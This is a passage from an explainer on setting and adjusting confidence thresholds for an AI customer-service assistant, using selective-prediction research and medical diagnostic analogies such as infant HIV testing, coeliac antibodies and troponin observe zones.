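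Trying many thresholds on a single set creates the same problem. Dong and Shinnou's proof accounts for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure among all the thresholds tried. Their experiments skip the division because, they argue, selective risk changes almost steadily with the threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that such steadiness matters by studying a related method that relies on a running total. With a target error rate of 10%, each correct answer lowers the total by 0.1 and each wrong one raises it by 0.9. The method accepts the loosest threshold at which the total is low enough. But the total goes up and down as the threshold loosens, and a short run of correct answers can bring it below the limit by luck. Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which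 the method's true error rate exceeds the target.

Their remedy starts from a strict threshold that other data have shown to be safe, and loosens it only enough to allow a limited number of additional answers. It uses separate data for each of four steps: proposing thresholds, certifying a safe one, setting the final one and testing it. Coverage increases only slightly if there is little room to loosen the safe threshold.

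### What it takes to certify an error rate below 1%

Suppose the airline wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its assistant's sent answers are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, where it is 4.95%. The airline therefore needs 299 sent answers without an error. With one error it would need 473 answers, and with two it would need 628. For a 5% limit, 59 answers without an error are enough.

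The 299 must be answers that the assistant would send. At 40% coverage, the airline has to collect about 750 questions to get them, but it only needs to check the answers above the threshold. If it tries ten thresholds and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among them, the requirement rises from 299 to 528 answers.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 answers right in a row. Marking mistakes can also make it fail. If the person or program marking the answers rejects 1% of the correct ones, about three of the 299 will be wrongly counted as errors.

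The same arithmetic applies to any result of zero. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that their method never exceeded its error limit in 500 trials, and noted that this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

### Thresholds for single claims

One doubtful claim is a poor reason to withhold the rest of a long reply. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) apply the threshold to each claim separately. The model writes a reply, splits it into short claims and outputs a confidence score for each. For any claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, scores those too, and keeps the most specific one that passes. If the claim that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 falls below the threshold, for example, the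 model might fall back to "July 1897" or "1897". If no version passes, it drops the claim. It then combines the remaining claims into a new reply.

Coverage has to be defined differently here, because a vaguer claim keeps part of the original's information. Goren and colleagues measure how much a claim narrows down the possibilities. If *N* is the number of people in a database and *m* the number who fit the claim, the claim's information is 1 − log *m* / log *N*. In their database of 12.4 million people, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, so switching to it keeps about 70% of the information.

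They tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. They compared methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is smaller when the error rate is lower across the range of coverage. Making doubtful claims vaguer, rather than deleting them, reduced this area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on the biographies. The advantage over simply asking the model to revise each doubtful claim was 7% to 8%.

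A vaguer claim isn't always useful. A passenger who asks what it costs to cancel learns little from "there is a fee". Deleting a claim can also make a true reply misleading. For example, the assistant might write that passengers can cancel for free, except on the cheapest fare. If the exception is deleted because it has a low score, passengers on that fare may think they can cancel for free too. An operator could avoid this by treating a rule and its exceptions as one claim.

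The operator must also decide whether a target applies to claims or to whole replies. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, a reply with 20 claims is entirely right only 67% of the time. But errors in the same reply often occur together, for instance because the model has confused two people, so claims from one reply are weaker evidence about the error rate than the same number of separate answers. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which also replaces doubtful claims with coarser ones, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count of unsupported claims. That bound assumes independent cases, so it can be too optimistic when many claims come from a few replies.

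### Conformal methods and their assumption

Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking past cases, and their guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that deletes low-scoring claims to try to keep at least, say, 90% of replies free of false claims.

Suppose the operator has 99 replies whose claims someone has checked. For each reply, the operator notes the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A threshold at that score would remove every false claim in the reply. The operator sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold. If a new reply is like the old ones, the unknown score of its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the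 threshold is at least 90%. In general, with *n* replies and a permitted failure rate α, the operator takes the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new replies. Unlike the bound in Dong and Shinnou's method, it doesn't give the operator 95% confidence in one particular threshold. It also doesn't measure how much of a reply is kept. If the scores are poor, the threshold will be so high that it removes most true claims as well.

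An empty reply contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If 40% of replies are empty and 10% of all replies contain a false claim, the error rate among non-empty replies is 10/60, or 17%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of non-empty replies and the error rate among them. They found many empty replies at strict targets, even though the models had reference texts. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search several times before answering.

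"Like the old ones" means that the old and new cases are exchangeable, so they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The bounds on selective risk also depend on this assumption, which a new prompt, a new kind of customer or a different model can break. Even a changed setting may break it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which guarantees still hold when an operator calibrates one configuration of a model and deploys another.

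Chen and colleagues deliberately violated the assumption. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to replies from a small open model, the share of replies without false claims fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test replies with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left far more replies empty.

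A threshold can still work under different conditions if it has a safety margin. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, took thresholds for detecting omissions from one dataset and applied them to another. The failure rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. Failure rates on the original data had been well below the limit, and this margin absorbed much of the change. *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for a new setting, because staying within the limit is no longer guaranteed.

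Even when the assumption holds, an average can hide a group of users with far more errors. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to keep the error rate among sent answers at or below 10% on a mixture of easy and hard questions. After a moderate change in the mixture, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Their alternative sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, divided by subject and difficulty. In the main tests on school science questions, it never exceeded the limit, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. Each group also needs at least 29 sent answers to certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence, even if none contain errors, and more if the operator certifies several groups at once.

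## Adjust the threshold to how common errors are

A threshold that was right when the operator set it can be wrong a year later if the model has improved or the users have changed, because wrong drafts may now be rarer or more common than in the set used for calibration. Doctors face the same problem when they use one test both in populations where a disease is common and in populations where it is rare. Among infants tested for HIV, infection became rarer within about ten years, and positive results became less reliable even though the tests had improved.

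### Infant HIV tests as infections become rarer

Babies of mothers with HIV carry their mothers' antibodies whether or not they have the virus, so an ordinary antibody test can't show which babies have it. Laboratories instead look for the virus itself with PCR, which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect. Haeri Mazanderani and Sherman (2019), in *Evolving complexities of infant HIV diagnosis within Prevention of Mother-to-Child Transmission programs*, give an example with a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that 99.9% of babies without HIV test negative. If 5% of the tested babies have HIV, 98% of the positive results are right, but if only 1% have it, that falls to 91%.

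If 10,000 babies take a test that misses no infections, and 5% of them are infected, there are 500 true positives and about 9.5 false ones. If 1% are infected, there are 100 true positives and 9.9 false ones. The number of false positives hardly changes, because nearly all the babies are free of the virus in both cases, but the number of true positives falls by four fifths.

In South Africa, early infection among babies exposed to HIV fell from more than 20% in 2004 to less than 2% by 2015, as more mothers and babies received antiretroviral drugs. A fall like this lowers a test's positive predictive value, and lowers it more if the test is less specific. Feucht, Forsyth and Kruger (2012), in *False-positive HIV DNA PCR testing of infants*, assumed a specificity of 99.4% and calculated a positive predictive value of 98.6% at a transmission rate of 30%, 94.8% at 10% and 62.5% at 1%.

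A false positive can put a baby on lifelong treatment, because treatment starts after the first positive result. A second sample is supposed to confirm the diagnosis. But *Implementing an Indeterminate Range for More Accurate Early Infant Diagnosis* (Vojnov, Penazzato and colleagues, 2019) reports that in some countries in sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10% of babies with a positive result get that second test.

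### How the WHO chose an indeterminate range

In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended an indeterminate range for all of these tests. The score is the cycle threshold, the number of rounds of copying before the virus becomes detectable. A high number means the sample contained little virus, and most false positives have high numbers.

Vojnov and colleagues describe a review of 32 studies that found 14,753 results that were not negative, 16.5% of them indeterminate. In the one study that reported final diagnoses, 76% of babies with an indeterminate result tested negative the second time. Multiplying the two figures gives 12.5%, so without an indeterminate range, about one in eight babies with a detectable result might start treatment unnecessarily. That estimate depends heavily on the single study behind the 76%.

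To place the boundary, the researchers used 2,077 first results from four African countries, each followed by a test on a new sample. An indeterminate range that starts at 30 cycles would include 98% of the false positives, but also 24% of the babies with HIV. The WHO chose to start at 33 cycles, which would include about 93% of the false positives and only 8% of the babies with HIV.

Applying these shares to the 10,000 babies shows how the trade-off depends on prevalence. (The combination is an inference, and it assumes that the shares stay the same as transmission falls.)

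| Babies with HIV | Range starts at | With HIV, in the range | Without HIV, in the range | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No range | – | – | 98.1% |
| 5% | 33 cycles | 40 | 8.8 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 30 cycles | 120 | 9.3 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | No range | – | – | 91.0% |
| 1% | 33 cycles | 8 | 9.2 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 30 cycles | 24 | 9.7 | 99.7% |

Moving the start of the indeterminate range from 33 to 30 prevents about half a false positive in either population. At 5% prevalence, it delays the diagnosis of 80 more babies with HIV, or about 170 for each false positive prevented. At 1%, it delays 16 more diagnoses, or about 32 for each false positive prevented. A wide range is therefore easier to justify when the disease is rare. In the cost-effectiveness model that Vojnov and colleagues cite, an indeterminate range also saves more money as transmission falls.

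Prevalence also changes what an indeterminate result means. When the range starts at 33, 82% of babies with an indeterminate result have HIV at the higher prevalence and 46% at the lower one. South Africa had its own range before the WHO did, and *Recommendations for the management of indeterminate HIV PCR results* lists falling transmission as one reason the country's cut-offs would probably have to change. The WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) still advise using a range.

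### The prevalence range in which a zone holds

A similar problem arises when researchers use blood tests for p-tau217, a protein linked to Alzheimer's, on people without symptoms. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease* (2025) covers 2,916 people with no cognitive impairment, a third of whom had amyloid. Positive results were right 79% of the time, so a positive result multiplied the odds of amyloid by about 7.5. If that factor stayed the same, 92% of positive results would be right in a clinic where 60% of patients had amyloid, and 46% in a population where 10% did.

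Confirming positive results with a brain scan or a spinal-fluid test raised the predictive value to 91%. To find 100 people with amyloid, this two-step approach would need 677 blood tests and 124 scans, compared with 536 scans if everyone went straight to the scanner. The blood test saves scans by raising the prevalence among the people who get one, from about 19% to about 81%. (The 19% is lower than the third in the study, so the screening estimate apparently assumes a population with less amyloid.)

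Wolf, Hasenclever and colleagues (2014), in *Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease*, went further and calculated the prevalence range in which their procedure, which includes an indeterminate zone, is reliable. Coeliac disease is an immune reaction to gluten that damages the gut, and doctors traditionally confirm it with a biopsy. The study measured antibodies in 1,071 children who had had a biopsy. A level at least ten times the upper limit of normal counted as positive, and a level below the limit counted as negative. Anything in between meant that a biopsy was needed. Wolf and colleagues called the procedure reliable if both predictive values were above 95%, with lower confidence limits above 90%.

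For the main antibody, a single cut-off at the upper limit of normal met this standard only when 35% to 64% of the tested children had the disease. With the zone, the range was 9% to 64%, and only 49 of 1,044 children needed a biopsy. (Both figures leave out 27 children whose bodies make too little of that type of antibody. When the researchers added a second antibody test to include them, the range was 9% to 57%.) The upper end stayed at 64% because both rules define a negative result the same way. The zone made only the criterion for a positive result stricter, and positive results are the ones that become unreliable when a disease is rare.

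Wolf and colleagues cite a prevalence of 0.14% to 5.5% for mass screening, which is below the range. At a prevalence of 1%, their data imply that about 76% of positive results would be right with the zone and 26% with the single cut-off. The 76% figure is very uncertain because the study had only two false positives outside the zone.

### Correcting a score for a new error rate

A confidence score also depends on the prevalence of correct drafts in the calibration set. Suppose 60% of an assistant's drafts in that set were correct, and drafts scored 0.80 were correct 80% of the time. If the operator then uses the assistant on easier questions, where 90% of its drafts are correct, the 0.80 is too low. Correcting it takes two steps.

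The first step removes the old prevalence from the score. A score of 0.80 means the odds that the draft is correct are 0.80/0.20 = 4. An average draft in the calibration set had odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The score's likelihood ratio is the factor by which it multiplied those odds, 4/1.5 = 2.67.

The second step applies the new prevalence. The odds for an average draft are now 0.90/0.10 = 9. Multiplying by 2.67 gives odds of 24 to 1, which is a probability of 24/25, or 0.96.

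If the new questions are harder and only 30% of drafts are correct, the average odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 2.67 gives 1.14, a chance of 0.53. In one line,

new odds = old odds × (new average odds / old average odds).

| Score in calibration | Likelihood ratio | Chance if 90% of drafts are correct | Chance if 30% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
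| 0.80 | 2.67 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 12.67 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

An operator who keeps a threshold of 0.80 on the old scores makes opposite mistakes in the two settings. On the easier questions, the assistant withholds drafts scored 0.50, which have an 86% chance of being right. On the harder ones, it sends drafts that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The operator can either correct every score or move the threshold to 0.40 for the easier questions and 0.93 for the harder ones.

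The correction needs only one new number, the share of drafts that are correct in current traffic. The operator can estimate it by marking a random sample of all drafts, both withheld and sent. If 90 of 100 are correct, the true share is probably between 82% and 95%, and a score of 0.80 would be corrected to between about 0.93 and 0.98. Building a new calibration curve would take about 100 marked drafts for each score.

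An operator can use the same arithmetic to state a range like the one in the coeliac study. Of the airline's 400 marked drafts, 69% were correct, and only those with a raw score of 0.99 were worth sending at a threshold of 0.80. Sending only those drafts remains the best policy as long as 43% to 71% of all drafts are correct. Above 71%, drafts scored 0.90 are worth sending too, and below 43% none are. The airline is close to the upper end, so a modest improvement in the model would be a reason to send the drafts scored 0.90 as well.

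### Error flags on more accurate models

Warnings about errors also become less reliable as models improve. Suppose a program flags wrong drafts with 90% sensitivity and specificity. The table gives its results on 1,000 drafts from an older model that is wrong 20% of the time and a newer one that is wrong 2% of the time.

| | 20% of drafts wrong | 2% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged | 180 | 18 |
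| Correct drafts flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flags that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Unflagged drafts that are correct | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Employees who review the flagged drafts will find that five in six are fine, and they may conclude that the program has broken, even though it works just as well as before. The program would need a specificity of about 99.2% for 69% of its flags on the newer model's drafts to be correct.

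Whether the flag is still useful depends on the costs. For the airline, a wrong answer costs 20 and escalating costs 4. Sending a flagged draft from the newer model therefore costs 0.155 × 20 = 3.1 on average, less than escalating it. The airline should ignore the flag once fewer than about 2.7% of all drafts are wrong. If a wrong answer cost 100, as it might for a drug dose, sending a flagged draft would cost 15.5 on average, so escalating it would still be better.

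These figures assume that the flag catches the same share of the newer model's errors as of the older one's. That is doubtful, because a better model may still make the repeated errors that are hardest to detect. The flag's sensitivity would then fall along with the error rate.

### When the kind of case changes

The odds correction works when the proportions of correct and wrong drafts change, but only if the scores within each group are distributed as before. Wolf and colleagues made the equivalent assumption that sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence. But a disease often changes in character when it becomes rarer, for instance because the remaining patients have milder forms. Changes in a test's accuracy that come from the mix of patients are called spectrum effects.

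Infant HIV testing has a strong spectrum effect. The drugs that prevent transmission also suppress the virus in the babies who still get infected. Before these drugs, infected babies usually had a lot of virus and were easy to diagnose. Haeri Mazanderani and Sherman report that more of them now have so little virus that they fall into the indeterminate range or test negative. The calculation for 10,000 babies kept the share of infected babies who fall into that range at 8%, which is probably too low for a programme that uses these drugs widely.

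An indeterminate result also means different things in different countries. In South African birth cohorts, about half of the babies with an indeterminate result had HIV. In Botswana, Ajibola, Moyo and colleagues screened 10,622 babies in the first four days of life, and only 2 of the 31 with an indeterminate result had HIV. Some of the difference arises because only about 0.4% of the Botswana group had HIV. The laboratories may also have defined the indeterminate range differently. A clinic in one country could therefore mislead parents by quoting the other country's figure.

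Grimbly's study of African languages tested the two kinds of change separately in a language model. Randomly discarding correct English answers until accuracy was as low as in the African languages did not change the AUROC gap between the languages. This made errors more common without changing how well the scores ranked the answers. Keeping only the hardest tenth of the English questions also lowered accuracy, but the English AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.54, barely better than chance. The models gave confident wrong answers to many of these questions, and correcting for the error rate cannot fix such scores.

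This could happen to an airline after a storm cancels hundreds of flights. Passengers start asking about compensation, and the share of correct drafts falls from 60% to 30%. The odds correction lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.53. But if the model answers every compensation question from one outdated rule, its wrong drafts may be as likely as its correct ones to score 0.80. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a compensation draft with that score is no more likely to be right than any other compensation draft.

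The operator can find out which kind of change has happened by marking about 100 new drafts as correct or wrong, then comparing the scores of each group with those of the same group in the calibration set. If the scores are similar in both comparisons, the odds correction is enough. Wolf and colleagues used this check to decide whether children under two needed their own cut-offs. Antibody levels were similar in younger and older children with coeliac disease, and also in younger and older children without it, so the researchers kept one set of cut-offs.

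### Tests on changed questions

Experiments confirm that calibration often weakens on unfamiliar questions, though the size of the effect varies. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a score based on agreement between answers in some languages and tests it in others. The score's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that also used token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities on new kinds of mathematics problems. The relationship between agreement and token probability had apparently changed between datasets. A complicated calibration method can therefore perform best in the operator's own test and still do worse than a simpler one when the questions change.

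Training can produce confidence that transfers better to new kinds of questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state calibrated confidence, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though it remained imperfect. Such transfer can't be guaranteed in advance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calibrates on one set of trivia questions, applies the result unchanged to another, and notes that no statistical guarantee covers the second set. It also cites earlier work in which an error-predicting program improved after training on some questions from outside its original subject. It is therefore sensible to add even a few examples of expected new question types to the calibration set.

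### One threshold or several

If error rates differ between groups of users, the operator has to decide whether each group should have its own threshold. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a single threshold of 0.9 in 51 languages. They gave services from three companies a fixed list of possible purposes for a user's request, and the services returned a probability for each. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a request for the time with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic response.

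This pattern held across 1,000 requests. With gpt-6-luna, coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference. When a service understood a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version still passed the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. Among the answers that passed, the error rate was at most 8.2% in every language. An operator who monitored only errors among sent answers would therefore miss the gap in coverage, and for gpt-6-luna the calibration error didn't reveal it either.

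Applying the odds correction to each language's accuracy would not be enough here, because the scores of correct answers are spread differently in the two languages. Among correctly understood requests, 72% of the English ones passed gpt-6-luna's threshold, compared with 51% of the Swahili ones. Each language needs its own calibration curve or threshold.

Separate thresholds don't make coverage equal, though. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold for a 5% error rate, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. They fitted each threshold on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, where the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time. An operator who wanted a safety margin would have to withhold even more answers.

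Separate thresholds can also be stricter than necessary. In Salem and colleagues' tests, a single threshold exceeded the 10% error limit in 9% to 11% of trials even when the question mix did not change. For the most accurate model, group thresholds cut the average error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the limit, but they also cut coverage from 85% to 48%. The model withheld many correct answers to be safer than the limit required.

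Medical researchers are also cautious about splitting patients into groups. Vojnov and colleagues found no evidence to justify a separate indeterminate range for babies tested at birth, who can have less virus than older babies, and asked for more research. A group needs enough cases to show that its scores behave differently, and a boundary based on a handful of cases may be worse than a shared one.

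Fairness can mean an equal error rate among sent answers or equal coverage, and with scores like these an operator can't provide both. Lowering the threshold for Javanese until its coverage matched English would send Javanese speakers more wrong answers, while keeping the error rate equal makes them wait for an employee more often. If a wrong answer does the same harm to every user, and so does a delay, the cost formula gives one threshold on the true chance of being correct, which the operator estimates with a separate calibration curve for each language. This gives every user the same protection against errors, but it doesn't make up for a model that works less well in their language.

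The formula can also make an existing disadvantage worse. If no employee speaks Javanese, escalation takes longer and costs more, which lowers the threshold, as it did at weekends. Javanese speakers would then get more wrong answers because the airline had not hired anyone who speaks their language. To avoid this, an airline can set the threshold as if help were equally quick in every language, and treat the extra waiting as a reason to hire.

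Improving the score avoids some of these choices. When Yao and colleagues translated each request into English first, the gap on correctly understood requests shrank to about one percentage point at the 0.9 threshold. With a separate threshold for each language and a 5% error target, translation narrowed English's lead on two of the three services but did not remove it. In Grimbly's tests on older open models, translation closed only about a quarter of the gap in AUROC between questions of equal difficulty in English. Translation is easy enough to try before setting separate thresholds. The operator still has to mark a sample of the translated requests, because a mistranslation can produce a confident answer to the wrong question.

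## Choose the next step for an uncertain answer

An operator who sets an answer threshold has to decide what the assistant does with drafts that fall below it. Emergency doctors face a similar decision about patients with chest pain. Their main blood test is often inconclusive for a fifth of these patients or more, and guidelines specify in advance what should happen to them.

### A third blood sample for chest pain

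Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. When a patient arrives with a suspected heart attack, the hospital measures troponin immediately and again an hour later. The table gives the European rules for one common troponin test, in nanograms per litre, as Reich, Yildirim and colleagues applied them at a hospital in Heidelberg (*Resolving the observe zone*, 2025).

| Result | Rule |
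|---|---|
| Rule-out | First level below 5 if symptoms began more than 3 hours earlier, or first level below 12 and a change of less than 3 |
| Rule-in | First level of 52 or more, or a change of 5 or more |
| Observe zone | Everything else |

The change matters because some patients have a raised level all the time, while a heart attack makes the level rise over several hours. Cardiologists call the indeterminate zone the "observe zone". In Heidelberg, 948 of 4,605 patients (20.6%) fell into it. The share was 22% to 37% in the groups that *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* describes, and 50% in an Asian study, *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome*.

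Since 2020, European guidelines have recommended a third sample three hours after the first for patients in the zone. The Heidelberg patients came between 2016 and 2018, when doctors could decide whether to take a third sample. The heart attacks in the next table are the kind that a heart tracing doesn't clearly show.

| Third sample | Patients | Heart attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time (2.5 to 3.5 hours) | 128 | 17 | 13% |
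| Later | 84 | 19 | 23% |
| None usable | 736 | 32 | 4% |

Only 13.5% of the patients in the zone had the third sample on time, and almost half of the heart attacks were among those without a usable one. Doctors did not necessarily miss these heart attacks, since they also used other evidence to diagnose patients. The low rate in the last row suggests that doctors retested the patients they were most worried about.

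Reich and colleagues compared two rules for reading the third sample. The European rule classifies every patient, while a stricter rule from the APACE study leaves some unclassified.

| Rule | Ruled out (heart attacks) | Ruled in (heart attacks) | Undecided (heart attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 170 (11) | 42 (25) | 0 |
| APACE | 40 (5) | 54 (25) | 118 (6) |

Both rules identified 25 of the 36 heart attacks. The APACE rule's reported sensitivity is higher (86% versus 69%) only because it counts the six undecided heart attacks as not missed. The European rule left no patients undecided, but one in 15 of the patients it cleared had had a heart attack. The gap in missed heart attacks was much larger in the APACE study itself, where the stricter APACE rule missed one among 564 patients and a version of the European rule missed 80, so a hospital should test either rule on its own patients.

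A third troponin level can't explain every uncertain result. Patients in the observe zone have few heart attacks or deaths in the first month, but after a year the rate is 8.1%, close to the 10% among patients who were ruled in. Of the 11 deaths in Heidelberg over three years, six were due to heart failure, cancer or sepsis. The guidelines therefore also recommend a heart ultrasound, which *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* describes as a way to look for other diseases that can put a patient in the zone.

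Hospitals don't always take the next step, even when they have a rule for it. In *A single centre prospective cohort study addressing the effect of a rule-in/rule-out troponin algorithm*, 390 patients with chest pain had an uncertain first result after the hospital introduced its new rules. Only 57% of them had a second test within 24 hours.

Faster testing also doesn't guarantee a faster decision. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported a trial with 67,624 emergency visits in 11 countries. Retesting after one hour was as safe as retesting after three, but the median stay was 309 minutes in both groups. The researchers suspect that waits for specialists and beds matter more. Similarly, an airline could speed up its assistant's searches without shortening passengers' waits if most of the delay is in the queue for an employee.

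### A costly measurement only for the middle range

Heart specialists use a simpler measurement to decide who needs a more involved one. To find out whether a narrowed artery needs widening, a doctor can pass a wire through it and compare the blood pressure on either side of the narrowing. The reference measurement, fractional flow reserve (FFR), requires a drug that increases blood flow, which adds time, cost and discomfort. The instantaneous wave-free ratio (iFR) uses the same wire without the drug.

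*Hybrid iFR-FFR decision-making strategy* (Petraco, Park and colleagues, 2013) proposes measuring iFR first. The doctor treats the narrowing if iFR is below 0.86 and leaves it alone if iFR is above 0.93. Only patients with values in between get the drug and the FFR measurement. The researchers calculated how many of 577 narrowings could be assessed without the drug at different levels of agreement with using FFR for everyone.

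| Agreement with FFR for everyone | Narrowings that avoid the drug |
|---|---|
| 85% | 88% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 99% | 31% |

The agreement figures overstate how well the drug-free measurement does by itself. At 95% agreement, the 43% of narrowings in the middle range get an FFR measurement, so they agree with FFR by definition. All the disagreements fall among the other 57%, where about 8% of the decisions differ. *Resting Full-Cycle Ratio versus Fractional Flow Reserve* reports a similar result for a newer drug-free measurement, which decided 101 of 200 cases and got nine of them wrong. An operator who sends hard questions to a stronger model should likewise measure errors among the answers that came from the cheaper model alone.

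The saving also depends on how many cases fall in the middle range. In a group with more severe disease, where fewer values were near the cut-off, the same boundaries would have avoided the drug for 77% of narrowings. If the cheap step costs *c*, the costly one *C*, and a share *m* of cases needs both, the average cost is *c* + *mC*. This saves money only if *c* < (1 − *m*)*C*. If 43% of cases needed both a small and a large language model, the small one would have to cost less than 57% of the large one's price, before counting its extra errors.

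Agreement with a reference test doesn't guarantee equally good outcomes. Two large trials randomly assigned patients to treatment decisions based on iFR alone or FFR alone. Eftekhari, Engstrøm and Christiansen (2023) combined the trials' results in *Instantaneous wave free ratio vs. fractional flow reserve and 5-year mortality* and found that 8.3% of the iFR group and 6.3% of the FFR group had died after five years. In one of the trials, Escaned, Travieso and colleagues (2025) found similar outcomes in both groups among patients left untreated, but more deaths and other serious events with iFR among treated patients. These findings don't fit well with the explanation that iFR led to more deaths by leaving dangerous narrowings untreated. Neither trial tested the two-step strategy.

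### Results to leave alone for now

Sometimes the best next step is to wait. Genetic laboratories sort the variants they find into five classes, from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). Those in the middle class are called variants of uncertain significance, and their chance of causing disease can be anywhere from 10% to 90%, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026). Chow's rule leaves the same range undecided at a threshold of 0.9. About a third of reports on multigene panels include a variant of uncertain significance.

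Doctors should not make irreversible decisions based on an uncertain genetic variant alone. *From Genomics to Precision Cardiology* gives the example of implanting a defibrillator. Doctors can look for other evidence, for instance by testing the parents or checking whether relatives with the disease carry the same variant. Otherwise, they wait for the laboratory to learn more.

Most uncertain genetic variants that laboratories reclassify turn out to be harmless. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* followed 2,715 people with uncertain variants, and 8.1% had one reclassified. About 11% of the reclassified variants moved up to a class that calls for action. In *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, reclassification took about three years on average.

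The rare upgrades can be very important. *Not "just a VUS"* describes a variant that causes a disease, fatal in newborns, among people of Mixtec ancestry. Two laboratories called the variant uncertain in the first two infants. Doctors at several hospitals then sent the laboratories clinical details, and both upgraded it before the ninth diagnosis. The doctors could not have connected the cases if the laboratories had not reported the uncertain variant.

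An operator can also keep a record of questions the assistant could not answer. Suppose passengers ask whether travel vouchers cover a new kind of storm cancellation, and the airline hasn't decided. The assistant can say so, advise them not to book a hotel on the assumption that the vouchers will cover it, and offer to send the answer later. When the airline publishes its rule, the operator can search the record for everyone who asked.

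### Matching the step to the doubt

A language model has several possible next steps. The medical counterparts in this table are inferences.

| Next step | Medical counterpart | Useful when | Wasted when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the model again | Repeat of a borderline tuberculosis test | Drafts vary at random | The model repeats the same error |
| Ask the user | Asking when the pain began | The user knows a fact that could change the answer | The user doesn't know it, or every reply leads to the same answer |
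| Retrieve sources | Heart ultrasound | A current document contains the answer | The document is outdated, or the search misses it |
| Consult another model | FFR after an unclear iFR | The other model makes different errors | Both models learned the same mistake |
| Answer in part | Reporting a variant without acting on it | Part of the draft is well supported | The doubtful part is what the user needs |

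The third troponin sample can settle a case because the patient's blood has changed since the earlier ones. Resampling an AI answer differs because an unchanged model with the same prompt has no more information three hours later. Waiting therefore helps only if the assistant consults a source that changes, such as a live flight database.

A more expensive step is sometimes better value. Suppose a draft has a 0.60 chance of being correct. As in the earlier airline example, a wrong answer costs 20 and escalating costs 4. The assistant escalates any draft that fails a check, and every check passes 95% of correct drafts. The other figures are invented.

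| Step | Price | Wrong drafts passed | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at once | – | – | 4.0 |
| Sample again | 0.2 | 75% | 6.7 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 40% | 4.8 |
| Compare with retrieved fare rules | 1.0 | 10% | 3.4 |

The most expensive check is the only one that costs less overall than escalating at once, because it catches many more wrong answers.

### Experiments with questions, searches and cascades

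Missing facts can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Med-CAM* (Halevy, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical benchmark in which the model first learns only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can ask a simulated patient for more. It cites earlier results for GPT-4, which answered 80% of the questions correctly with the full patient record and 42% without it. Clarifying questions can recover at most that difference, and only if the model asks for the right facts.

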